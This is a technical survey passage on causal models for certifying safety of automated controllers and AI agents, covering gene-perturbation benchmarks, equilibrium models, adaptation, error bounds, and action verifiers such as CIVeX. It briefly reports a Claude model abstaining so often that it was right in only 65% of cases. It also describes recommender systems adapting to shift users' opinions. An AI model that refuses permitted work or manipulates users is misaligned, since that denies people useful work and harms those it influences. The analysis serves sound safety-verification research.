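Biologists face the same problem with real interventions. They can raise or lower a gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, too many to test. Several groups have therefore trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to predict the effects of untested combinations.

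Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple alternatives. To test predictions for new combinations, they used data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested on the other half. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than a simple alternative that used no data on pairs and added the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale.

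This result supports additivity as an approximation, but about 4% of the measurements on pairs (5,035 of 124,000) differed from the sum of the single effects by more than chance would explain. The additive rule cannot predict these interactions, and none of the deep models found them better than a rule that always predicts no change. Two treatments that are harmless separately but dangerous together would be such an interaction, so a verifier could not rely on either kind of model to catch it.

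For single-gene perturbations that were absent from training, no deep model consistently predicted the response better than a linear model, or even better than the average response across the training perturbations. The best approach was a linear model that represented each gene using data from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells helped little. The useful information came from other interventions, as one would expect if observing cells differs from intervening on them.

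Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline did better than the leading deep models. *Systema* (2025), which covers ten datasets, found that simple averages did about as well as established methods.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a reply from October 2025, argues that the negative results for deep learning largely reflect flawed measures of accuracy. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets and found that their rankings can depend on how many genes the score includes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from 2026, describes the question as still open.

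Newer models have narrowed the gap but have not closed it. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts responses in cell types it was not trained on. The model came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. When the measuring technique changed as well as the cell type, all five deep models had an average error at least ten times that of a rule that predicts no change.

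*The Delta Gap* (2026) helps explain why new targets are so difficult. On one large dataset, the average response to the training genes had a correlation of 0.27 with the true response to a new gene, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for two versions of GEARS, a well-known deep model. Averaging only the responses to the training genes with the most similar effects would raise the correlation to 0.59, though selecting those genes requires knowing the true response. The tested interventions therefore contain much of the information needed to predict a new one, but the models cannot identify which of them it resembles, which is the same translation problem as in the example of water on the roof.

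Public competitions have had similar results. In 2025, more than 300 teams tried to predict how human stem cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure, and the winning team had built simple statistics from the training data into its neural network. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the next, harder contest, in which teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen no interventions. Illumina (2026), the sequencing company that won in November, credits its own large cell atlas for its win.

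### Causal world models in language-model agents

Language-model agents often work through separate software modules, such as one for payments and another for shipping, and an action in one can change what happens in the next. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proposes a method for such agents called Causal Compose. It records what each module does and how the others respond, and keeps a causal link when a response follows an action. Before the agent acts, the method checks whether the prerequisites are met and predicts the action's downstream effects.

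Song and Cai prove that, with enough trials, the method is unlikely to miss a true link. But their rule keeps a link after a single successful check, and the theorem does not limit how many false links the rule keeps. An agent that saw a payment update followed by an unrelated delivery might record a link between the two.

In their tests, Causal Compose completed more tasks than a world model that learns only from sequences of events. On ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, Causal Compose had a success rate of 49.6%, compared with 37.3% for the other model. On the retail part of τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, the rates were 54.9% and 33.3%, and on the airline part they were 39.1% and 33.3%.

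Giving agents a correct causal graph was not enough to produce these gains. Agents that received the true graph completed 42.5% of the household tasks, and agents with no world model completed 41.8%, a difference of one task. In a separate test on τ-bench, displaying the current goal more prominently raised the success rate of agents with the same true graph from 45% to 75%. The way the prompt presents information can therefore matter more than whether the information is causal, so it is hard to say how much of Causal Compose's advantage comes from causal structure. Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

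The simulations better isolate the effect of causal structure. As the strength of a hidden confounder increased from 0 to 1, the sequence model's mean squared error under intervention rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. But the true structure was available by design. The tests with real agents measured completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while its model is wrong about every action it decided not to take. A verifier would instead need to have the model predict the results of untried actions, then carry out those actions somewhere safe to check the predictions.

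## Actions that change the mechanisms themselves

Predictions about untried actions have so far assumed that every other mechanism stays the same, but some actions break this assumption. A modeller can often fix the model by adding variables until every equation is autonomous again. But the added equations may fail under yet another action, so a verifier also needs to know whether the model can reach a point where no more variables are needed.

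### A bathtub at rest

Water runs into a bathtub at 2 units a minute and drains at a rate equal to half the depth. Each unit of water raises the depth by one unit. The depth rises when it is below 4 and falls when it is above 4, so it settles at 4, where the outflow is also 2 units a minute.

An analyst might measure many such bathtubs, with different taps and drains, but always after the water level has stopped changing. In every one, the outflow equals the inflow. The depth equals the outflow divided by k, which measures how freely the drain runs and is 1/2 in the bathtub above. In the simplest causal model of these data, the inflow determines the outflow, and the outflow and the drain determine the depth.

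| Action | Prediction of the model fitted at rest | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outflow 2, depth 4 | The same |
| Turn the inflow up to 3 | Outflow 3, depth 6 | The same |
| Widen the drain to k = 1 | Outflow 2, depth 2 | The same |
| Hold the depth at 1 | Outflow 2 | Outflow 0.5 |
| Hold the outflow at 1 | Depth 2 | The water rises until the bath overflows |

The model is right about the tap and the drain. To hold the depth at 1, someone has to bail out 1.5 units a minute, and the drain then carries only the other 0.5. The model does worse in the last row, where a pump that removes one unit a minute replaces the drain. It predicts a shallow bath, but the bath overflows.

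These errors arise because the model attaches its equations to the wrong variables. "Outflow equals inflow" is the condition for the depth to stop changing, so it should be the equation for the depth, but the model uses it for the outflow. The model then solves the law of the drain for the depth and uses that as the depth's equation. Surgery on the depth therefore deletes the law of the drain, even though it still holds, and leaves the model assuming that outflow equals inflow when this is no longer true.

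### When a model fitted at rest survives

In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) works out when a model of a system at equilibrium still gives the right causal structure after an intervention. Dash calls a variable self-regulating if it appears in the equation for its own rate of change. Treating such a variable as being at equilibrium keeps the structure correct under any intervention. If a variable affects its own rate of change only through other variables in the model, the equilibrium model will have the wrong structure when someone holds that variable fixed. Dash proves this failure for models without causal loops within a single moment, and leaves open whether it holds for all other models.

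The bathtub's depth changes at the rate inflow − outflow. The depth isn't in that expression and affects the rate only through the outflow, so the bathtub fails the test. If the analyst had left the outflow out of the model, the rate would be inflow − depth/2, which contains the depth. The settled model "depth = 2 × inflow" would then be safe, though it couldn't be used to answer questions about the outflow. The cooling plant's temperature passes the test if a hotter plant loses heat faster. For instance, its rate of change might be 2L − V + N₃ − T, which is zero when T = 2L − V + N₃.

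Dash also proves that in every system of the kind that fails, holding certain variables fixed prevents the original variable from settling. In the bathtub, the outflow is such a variable. The proof assumes that a variable needs some feedback on itself to be stable.

More data from settled bathtubs would not reveal the problem. Dash simulated a bathtub whose water pressure, outflow and depth adjust at different speeds, and ran a standard causal search algorithm on sets of 10,000 snapshots, each set taken after a different delay. At short delays, the algorithm could recover graphs in which the depth affects the outflow. At delays of 1,000 steps or more, it could recover the graph in which the outflow affects the depth. At delays between 20 and 750 steps, it never found any of the expected graphs. The graph recovered after the long delays correctly describes the data taken then, so it would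 pass any statistical check on those data.

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger (2021) replies that models fitted to systems at rest are no less adequate than the models Dash prefers. In one of his examples, a piston sits on top of a gas. While the piston moves freely, the weight on it determines the pressure, and pressure and temperature determine the volume. If someone pushes a pin through the wall to hold the piston still, volume and temperature determine the pressure instead. The free-piston model wrongly predicts the effect of inserting the pin, and the pinned-piston model can't predict the effect of removing it. The second failure is harder to notice because standard notation has a symbol for setting a variable but none for letting it go.

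Weinberger makes a good case that neither model is better in general. A verifier therefore also needs to check the action of releasing a variable. A controller that keeps the bathtub's depth at 1 by bailing out water may have a valid certificate while it runs, but the water rises back to 4 when the controller switches off.

### Recording when each equation holds

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, propose a repair that keeps the settled description. In a structural causal model, an equation holds unless someone intervenes on the variable on its left. In their causal constraints models, each equation instead comes with an explicit list of the interventions under which it holds. In one of their examples, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The bathtub would have two entries:

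- Outflow = inflow, unless someone holds the depth.
- Outflow = k × depth, unless someone holds the outflow.

With the depth held at 1, only the law of the drain applies, and it gives the correct outflow of 0.5. With the outflow held at 1, the balance of flows still applies and requires that outflow to equal the inflow of 2. The model then has no solution, which is correct because the depth never settles.

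If the pump removes exactly 2 units a minute, the water stays at the depth it had when the pump started. The model therefore needs another entry, "depth = starting depth", which applies only while someone fixes the outflow and not the depth.

Blom and colleagues prove that a structural causal model sometimes can't represent this kind of dependence on the starting state. In their example, an enzyme binds to another molecule, turns it into a product and comes free again. Holding any three of the four concentrations fixed determines the equation for the fourth, so such experiments determine all four equations. These equations don't include the starting amounts, and together they have many solutions. So the model doesn't determine which solution the reaction reaches, which depends on the initial amount of enzyme.

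A causal constraints model provably exists for every system whose equations of motion have a unique solution under each intervention. This result has limited practical use because the proof writes a separate entry for every set of variables that someone could hold fixed, which means about a million entries for 20 variables. To get a short list like the one for the bathtub, the modeller has to start from the equations of motion and any quantities that the system conserves. Causal constraints models are therefore a way to write down knowledge of the dynamics, which data from the system at rest cannot supply alone.

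A modeller could also use the equations of motion directly, if they are known. "The depth changes at the rate inflow − outflow" and "outflow = k × depth" are both autonomous. These equations also cover temporary disturbances, which a settled model ignores. If someone tips in 3 units of water, the depth jumps to 7 and takes about 49 seconds to fall back below 6. This violates a specification that forbids depths above 6, even though the resting depth is 4 before and after. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* takes a similar approach to James Watt's steam-engine governor, because standard causal models usually have neither loops nor rates of change. Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016) extend structural causal models to interventions that vary over time, as controllers' interventions usually do, and *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) lists later versions for systems with continuous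 random disturbances.

A modeller could keep adding rates of change for a long time. In Dash's bathtub, the outflow doesn't follow the depth instantly either, because pressure first has to build up at the drain. Dash points out that if every cause takes time to act, every equation we learn from data describes something that has already settled on a finer timescale. But the pressure in the bathtub is self-regulating, so it is safe to treat it as settled. The modeller can stop adding detail once every variable treated as settled is self-regulating, provided the specification doesn't depend on what happens before those variables settle.

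### Actions that bundle several changes

Some actions seem to replace one mechanism but have no definite effect, because their descriptions are ambiguous. The standard example, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is lowering a patient's total cholesterol. The total combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which in the example protects against it. Reducing LDL helps the patient and reducing HDL does harm, even if both lower the total by the same amount, so "set total cholesterol to 180" doesn't specify an intervention.

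Randomisation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the plant's coolant pipe splits into two branches, one past the hot machinery and one through an empty storeroom, and the logs record only the total flow. In a randomised trial, a technician always divides the flow equally, so each extra unit of total flow cools the machinery by half a unit. That estimate is correct for an equal split, but a controller that has to raise the total flow as cheaply as possible might send all the extra coolant through the storeroom, where it doesn't cool the machinery.

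The obvious fix is to replace the total with its components. If the model kept the total and its components as separately adjustable variables, a verifier could consider an impossible case, such as a total of 180 made up of 100 and 50. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises modellers to choose variables whose values never rule each other out, and to make clear how someone would measure and set each one. A causal constraints model can include both the total and its components because it can mark a definition as holding under all interventions, so contradictory settings have no solution.

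Components may have components of their own, and in medicine it can be hard to say where to stop splitting them. This is easier for a verifier, because an automated system acts through a fixed set of commands. "Send 2 volts to the motor on the first branch" is unambiguous, unlike "raise the flow." If the model treats commands as the actions and everything else as their effects, the splitting ends at the system's own outputs. The drawback is that the model needs equations for how each command affects the plant.

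A single command can also change several variables directly. Philosophers call such an action fat-handed, and Weinberger notes that modellers should not use the do-operator to represent it as an intervention on one variable. Suppose that cutting the plant's power makes a spring close the valve to −1 and also stops some of the machines, which lowers the load by one unit. A verifier who modelled the power cut as do(V = −1) would calculate an overheating risk of 18.6%, but the real risk is 3.7%. The verifier could easily underestimate the risk instead, for example if the cut also stopped a fan. Adding an arrow from the command to each variable it changes directly fixes the error, as long as engineers know which variables those are.

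Learned variables make this harder. A neural network trained on the plant's sensors might describe its state with z₁ = L + V and z₂ = L − V instead of load and valve opening. Because 2L − V equals z₁/2 + 3z₂/2, the network would predict the temperature just as well. But setting z₁ to 0 while leaving z₂ alone means moving the load and the valve by equal amounts in the same direction, and the controller has no command that does this. The model would still return a probability for it. Such a mismatch could explain why Madapathi's planner did so badly when its causal model used learned latent variables. Good predictions alone cannot tie the learned variables to real actions, but training on data that record which command was active can help.

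### People and systems that adapt

Mechanisms that consist of someone's decisions can change because the decision-maker learns about an action. The Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is an early statement of this problem. Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

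Kenton and colleagues represent changes to mechanisms by adding a node to the causal graph for each mechanism. In their smallest example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 90%. The mouse goes right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed to 10%, an ordinary structural causal model keeps the mouse's rule, "go right", and predicts that the mouse will get the cheese 30% of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change goes left and still gets it 70% of the time.

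The extended graph has nodes for the mouse's rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. Arrows run from the ice and the cheese to the rule, because the mouse would change its rule if either changed. These arrows matter only when a change lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it. If someone moves the cheese in a single run, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse goes right as usual.

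Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. To find agents by experiment, a researcher varies one mechanism at a time while fixing the others, and records which mechanisms respond. The researcher then cuts a variable off from everything it affects. If the variable's mechanism stops responding, the mechanism had been adapting for the sake of those effects.

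The plant's load depends partly on how hard staff choose to run the machines. If they come to trust the new controller and raise the average load from 0 to 1, the temperature under do(V = 0) has mean 2 and variance 5, and the chance that it exceeds 3 rises from 9.0% to 32.7%. Meeting the 5% limit would now require a valve opening of at least 2.68, which is outside the tested range. The graph of the four variables still has no arrow from valve to load, since opening the valve for an hour doesn't change that hour's load, but it omits the effect of the controller's rule on the rule staff use to set the load.

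A short trial would not detect this, because staff would not have time to get used to the controller. An invariance test on the temperature would also miss it, because T = 2L − V + N₃ still holds and load and valve are still the direct causes of temperature. The certificate fails because it also depends on the distribution of the load. Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that we can't expect mechanisms to be independent of one another if one of them is an agent's decision rule or affects what the agent would choose.

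Adaptation can completely cancel the benefit of a safety measure. Suppose staff raise the average load by half a unit for each unit the controller habitually opens the valve. The extra load then adds exactly as much heat as the extra coolant removes. The risk is 9.0% at every setting, so no fixed valve opening meets the specification, even though opening the valve wider in any single hour still cools the plant.

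Software adapts too, sometimes through its training process. Some researchers worried that recommender systems would push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks. An ordinary graph shows no incentive for such a system to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether the incentive exists depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fitted the model to past clicks, the way users react to recommendations affects the predicted clicks, and through them the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, but the ordinary graph looks the same whether or not the model was fitted to past clicks.

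Adding the staff's response to the plant's model makes the model correct again for as long as that response stays the same. But staff may respond differently once managers pay a bonus for output, and managers may introduce the bonus because the plant has a safety certificate. One way to avoid adding each new response to the model is to model what people want and derive their behaviour from that. The main theorems of Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent chooses optimally under every change, which is a strong assumption to make about staff on a night shift. When several agents adapt to each other, there may also be more than one stable outcome, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. A system such as a recommender may also change what people want.

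Engineers can sometimes avoid modeling how people will react by limiting what they can do. If a mechanical governor kept the average load at or below 1, a valve opening of 2.68 would be enough whatever the staff believed about the controller, provided that the cooling equation still held at that opening and the load varied no more than before.

### Shared parts

Two mechanisms can look independent for years because a resource they share has never run short. For example, the plant's pump might deliver up to 10 litres a minute and also serve a second hall, which needs 5. The plant normally takes 4. As long as it takes no more than 5, its use doesn't affect the second hall, so trials within this range would find no connection. If a controller takes 7, the second hall gets only 3 and starts to overheat. The same kind of hidden link appeared in the earlier example, where opening the valve and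 the vent together tripped the circuit their motors shared.

A larger model restores autonomy here. The flow to the second hall is the smaller of 5 and whatever the plant has left, and this equation holds at every valve setting. Boone makes a related point about a mousetrap. If pulling back the hammer also changed the strength of the spring through some unknown mechanism, this would show that the diagram lacked an arrow, not that the trap's mechanisms couldn't be separated. But engineers have to know about the shared part before it runs short, and they can't learn about it from data collected while there is plenty.

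The pump draws on the building's electricity supply, which draws on the grid, so the modeller could go on adding resources. The modeller can reasonably stop at any resource whose spare capacity exceeds the most that the system could use. Where there is no such margin, engineers can create one with a quota. For example, a valve that physically limits the plant to 5 litres a minute makes it unnecessary to model the second hall. Similarly, an agent that can start any number of jobs may slow down the monitoring program if they share a server, so engineers can give the monitor its own machine.

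### New pathways

An action can also make one variable affect another that it did not affect before. In the plant's original model, the alarm has no effect on the temperature. Suppose a controller now opens the valve by one unit for each unit on the alarm, so that V = A. Solving the equations for the settled plant gives T = (2L + N₃ − N₄)/2, which has variance 1.5, and the chance of overheating is only 0.7%. But the alarm's errors now affect the temperature. If the sensor starts to read two units too low, the risk rises to 5.1%, which is above the limit. With the valve held at 0, the same fault would not change the risk.

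Ordinary surgery handles this case because the new connection lies entirely inside the equation that the controller replaces. The verifier can write the controller's known rule into the model, but the resulting model contains a loop, so the verifier must also check that the plant settles.

Connections outside the controller are harder to foresee. To save energy, a controller with wider powers might open a disused duct between the plant and the second hall, and the second hall's load would then affect the plant's temperature. Or it might publish its planned valve settings, and software elsewhere in the company might start using them to schedule heavy jobs. Logs made before these changes would not record either connection.

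Some systems form new connections by themselves. Besides systems with backup parts, Boone describes ones that reorganise when a part fails, so that other causal relationships appear or change. He imagines a petrol engine that responds to failed spark plugs by turning itself into a diesel engine and refining its own fuel. He thinks something similar is fairly common in certain biological systems. A model could include the reorganisation as another mechanism, caused by the failure, if someone had seen it happen or understood the system well enough to expect it.

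In principle, a modeller could list every possible connection in advance and give each one a switch. Four variables allow 12 arrows, of which the plant's original model has four. Forty sensors allow 1,560, and there would be no data on the strength of any connection that had always been off. The list would still omit connections to things outside the model, such as the scheduling software. Adding connections has no natural end, unlike splitting bundled actions, which stops at the system's commands. For the plant, welding the duct shut and keeping the controller off the company network is much easier than modelling everything the controller might connect.

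## Checking an action or policy against a causal model

To check a policy, a verifier replaces the equations for the variables that the policy controls, calculates the probability of each forbidden outcome, and compares it with the limit in the safety specification. For the cooling plant at a fixed valve setting, this takes one line of arithmetic. Bounding the error in the result is harder, because the remaining equations may be inaccurate or may change once the policy runs.

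### How model error adds up

Suppose a model predicts the next state of a system with an error of at most 0.0001 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model's probability for any event at the next step is then within 0.01 percentage points of the real one. Over 100 steps, these errors add up to at most 1 percentage point, so if the verifier certifies a 0.1% risk of an accident in the model, the real risk is at most 1.1%.

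We can see why the errors add by imagining the model and the real system running side by side from the same state. When two distributions differ by 0.0001 in total variation, we can sample them jointly so that the results differ with probability 0.0001. While the two runs agree, they are in the same state, so the next step separates them with probability at most 0.0001. The chance that they separate within 100 steps is therefore at most 1%. An accident can happen in reality but not in the model only if the runs have separated.

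Most of the 1.1% comes from model error, so a safer policy would barely lower it. After 10,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

An error of 0.0001 is also hard to achieve. In the plant, the noise in the temperature equation has a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.00025 in the mean produces a total variation of 0.0001. Estimating a mean that precisely takes about 16 million independent records. Total variation is strict because it covers every event, while a specification usually concerns only a few. If a unit of coolant actually lowers the temperature by 0.9, not by 1 as the model assumes, the total variation at V = 1 and a known load is 4 percentage points, but the risk of overheating rises only from 3.7% to 4.1%. A verifier with a causal model can often get a tighter result by working out how an error in one mechanism would affect the outcome in the specification.

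The bound requires the error limit to hold in every state the policy reaches and for every action it takes, but developers usually measure the average error on logged data. If an action makes up one in 1,000 logged steps, the model could have an error of 0.1 on that action and add only 0.0001 to the average. For a policy that takes this action at every step, the bound would reach 100% after ten steps. For an action that isn't in the logs, there may be no error limit unless the verifier assumes one, for instance by limiting the slope of the mechanism.

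### A robust certificate for the plant

The plant's owners want the temperature to exceed 3 with probability at most 5%, and the controller can't see the load. If the valve is at v and the mean load is μ, the temperature is normal with mean 2μ − v and variance 5. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the requirement is

2μ − v + 1.645 × √5 ≤ 3, or v ≥ 0.68 + 2μ.

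With a mean load of 0, the valve has to be open to at least 0.68. But staff may run the machines harder once they trust the controller, so engineers might assume only that the mean load is between 0 and 1. A robust certificate has to hold for every value in that range. The risk rises with the load, so the worst case is a mean load of 1, where the valve has to be open to at least 2.68.

The other assumptions affect different parts of the calculation. Each row below gives the smallest opening that still meets the limit when one of them is weakened.

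| Change to the assumptions | Opening needed, mean load 0 | Opening needed, mean load up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 2.68 |
| The calculated risk may be too low by 0.5 percentage points | 0.79 | 2.79 |
| The load's standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1 | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| A unit of coolant lowers the temperature by only 0.8 | 0.85 | 3.35 |
| Opening the valve beyond 2 has no further effect | 0.68 | No opening is enough |

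A weaker coolant effect adds only 0.17 to the required opening when the mean load is 0, but 0.67 when the load may be higher. Allowing for a higher load therefore makes the certificate depend more on the coolant effect.

Allowing for a heavier load also moves the valve to settings with less data. An opening of 2.68 is 1.9 standard deviations from the average in the original logs. Operators opened the valve that far in only about 3% of hours, compared with 32% for openings above 0.68. If the cooling levels off at 2, the risk with a mean load of 1 stays at 9.0% however far the valve opens. An engineer who allows for a heavier load and takes 2.68 from the formula as the safe choice may therefore be replacing a doubtful assumption about staff with one about pipes.

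The owners could run supervised trials near 2.68 to find out. They could also use a governor to keep the mean load below 0.66. A valve setting of 2 would then be enough, and the randomised trials already covered that setting.

### Bounding a decision rule over many interventions

The worst case in the plant is clearly the heaviest load, but in a model with dozens of variables, the worst combination of changes may be hard to find. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives a fast way to bound the worst case when every variable has finitely many values. The user supplies a causal model, a decision rule, a bad event and a list of variables whose mechanisms may change. The method returns an upper bound on the probability of the bad event under any change to those mechanisms, including changes that give a variable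 new causes, as long as no loops result.

In a simplified example, a plant's load is heavy in 20% of hours. With a heavy load, the plant overheats 30% of the time if the valve is closed and 5% if it is open. With an ordinary load, the figures are 2% and 1%. The operators open the valve only when the load is heavy, so the plant overheats in 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6% of hours.

Now suppose any rule based on the load might replace the operators' rule. We take the worse valve position for each load, instead of averaging over the operators' choices, and get 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. No such rule can do worse, provided the load and the temperature keep their mechanisms. If the load's mechanism may change too, we also take the worse load, and the bound becomes 30%.

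Wang and colleagues compile the model and the decision rule into a network of additions and multiplications. They replace addition with a maximum wherever the network sums over the possible values of a variable that an intervention can change, and then evaluate the network once. In one test, this single evaluation covered about 10³⁶ possible interventions. The result is an upper bound that can exceed the true worst case, because the value chosen at a maximum may depend on information that isn't available to the real mechanism. But in their main tests, the bound was at most 1.6 percentage points above the value for the worst intervention that a separate search found.

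Their main example is an insurer that predicts whether a driver's medical costs will be high. The insurer loses money when it predicts low costs and the costs turn out to be high, which happens in 2.5% of cases in the original model. If drivers can change their recorded driving history, the bound on this rate rises to 7.2%. The classifier always predicts low costs for drivers with no recorded history, so a driver who can hide an accident can always get that prediction. If drivers can instead change the cushioning in their cars, the bound is 6.1%. Cushioning isn't an input to the classifier, so changing it doesn't affect the prediction, but worse cushioning leads to more injuries. If drivers can change the driving history, the cushioning and the model of car, the bound is 13.9%.

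An ordinary robustness test, which perturbs the inputs to a classifier, would miss the cushioning. But Wang and colleagues take the causal model and all its probabilities as given, and leave uncertainty about the probabilities to future work. If the true chance of overheating with a heavy load and a closed valve were 40%, the 7.6% in the plant example would be wrong, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

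### Checking one action at a time

Nobody can list in advance everything that a language-model agent might do with access to a database. An alternative is to check each action just before it runs. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a verifier that does this using a causal graph that engineers have fixed beforehand. For each proposed action, CIVeX estimates the average effect on a chosen measure of utility and returns one of four verdicts:

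- **Execute.** The effect is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it if the graph is right. A one-sided lower confidence bound on the effect is at least zero, and the action's cost is within a set limit.
- **Reject.** The effect is identifiable, but the confidence bound is below zero or the cost is too high.
- **Experiment.** The effect is not identifiable, but the action is cheap and reversible, so the agent can try it in a randomised trial.
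- **Abstain.** The effect is not identifiable, and a trial would cost too much or could not be undone.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to speed up queries. The graph contains two recorded confounders, query volume and write volume. After adjusting for both, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, and returns "execute". If the graph also contained a hidden confounder, the verdict would be "experiment".

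In the plant example, CIVeX's decision depends on how the graph represents the load. Suppose an agent proposes to close the valve by one unit. This saves coolant worth 0.5 in utility but raises the temperature by one unit, which lowers utility by 1, so the true effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the graph includes the load and the logs record it, CIVeX finds this effect and rejects the action. If the graph marks the load as hidden, CIVeX requests an experiment. But if the engineers left the load out of the graph, CIVeX treats the raw correlation in the logs as the effect. The valve then seems to have no influence on temperature, so CIVeX estimates the effect on utility as +0.5 and executes the action.

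Rovai proves that if a verifier approves every action that looks beneficial in the logs, its rate of harmful executions is at least the share of proposed actions that are harmful but look beneficial. Rovai also proves that the probability that an action is harmful and CIVeX executes it is at most α, provided that the graph is correct, the logs contain both choices for comparable cases, and the confidence bounds are valid. With 95% bounds, α is 5%.

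The proof does not limit the share of executed actions that are harmful, although the paper sometimes describes the guarantee that way. Suppose an agent proposes 950 slightly harmful actions and 50 beneficial ones. CIVeX could execute 47 of the harmful actions and all 50 beneficial ones without breaking the 5% limit, and almost half of the executed actions would then be harmful. The guarantee is also about average effects. An action that usually saves a little time but occasionally deletes a database can have a positive average effect. The "risk" limit in the rule for executing actions limits cost, so it doesn't exclude such an action.

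CIVeX executed no harmful actions in the benchmark's 1,890 simulated cases of database, caching and similar operations. When hidden confounding was mild, it made the right decision in 80% of cases, while a simple baseline that followed the logs was right every time. When Rovai made the confounding strong enough to reverse the apparent effects, CIVeX was right in 85% of cases, and the baseline executed a harmful action in 28%. A version of Claude Opus that received the same graph and reasoned step by step also executed no harmful actions under this stronger confounding, but was right in only 65% of cases because it abstained so often.

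With strong confounding, all of CIVeX's advantage over doing nothing came from the "experiment" verdict. Whenever CIVeX returned that verdict, the benchmark supplied data from a perfect randomised trial. Without those data, CIVeX abstained every time. These results support requesting an experiment when logs are not enough to answer the question, but real experiments take time and can do damage.

Rovai also tested wrong graphs by relabelling recorded confounders as hidden. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, and it executed fewer beneficial ones. But this kind of error only makes CIVeX more cautious. The test did not include graphs that omit a confounder without marking it as hidden, which is the error that made CIVeX close the plant's valve.

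*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) limits the damage from a bad model in another way. It combines an ordinary trained controller with a learned causal model of how the state changes at each step. The model simulates a few short sequences of actions and recommends one. The recommendation counts only if the model's predictions were accurate enough during an initial calibration period and its preferred action is already the controller's first choice. It counts less when the controller is confident.

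Zhang and colleagues prove that these rules never change the controller's first choice, so the causal model can't make the system act better or worse, however accurate it is. If the controller's first choice is dangerous, the system still takes it. Zhang and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee safety.

They tested the system on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. On the first, the learned graph had an average F1 score of 0.59, well above chance, but runs with better graphs did not perform better (r = −0.15), which is unsurprising because the model couldn't change the chosen action. On the pendulum, forcing the system to follow the causal model's plans had made performance worse in earlier trials. The model stayed switched off in all ten test runs, but a fixed rule switches it off for any task with more than two possible actions,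 so these runs provide little evidence about whether the system can detect a bad model.

### When several causal models fit

Every method so far uses one causal model. If several remain plausible given the data, a verifier could average their predictions or use the most pessimistic one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose something in between. Each candidate model, or theory, τ has a posterior weight w(τ), which reflects how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. It also predicts a probability of harm h(τ) for a proposed action. The cautious theory c is the one with the highest value of w(τ) × h(τ), so it has to be both plausible and pessimistic.

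The proof is short. With enough independent observations, the true theory τ* has the largest weight of all. Then

w(τ*) h(τ*) ≤ w(c) h(c) ≤ w(τ*) h(c).

The first step holds because c has the highest product, and the second because τ* has the largest weight. Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(c), so the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory predicts. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

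It assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, with a weight above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. Causal theories often break the second assumption. In the plant's original logs, which don't record the load, the true theory and the theory that the valve does nothing predict exactly the same data, so longer logs never change their relative weights.

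Suppose these are the only two candidate theories, and the true one starts with a weight of 10%. At V = 0, the true theory predicts a 9.0% risk of overheating and the false one predicts 4.2%. Multiplying each risk by its theory's weight gives 0.9 percentage points for the true theory and 3.7 for the false one, so the false theory counts as the cautious one and the "bound" is 4.2%. That passes the 5% limit, as does the weighted average of the two predictions, 4.6%. The cautious theory gives the right answer only if the true theory starts with a weight of at least about 32%.

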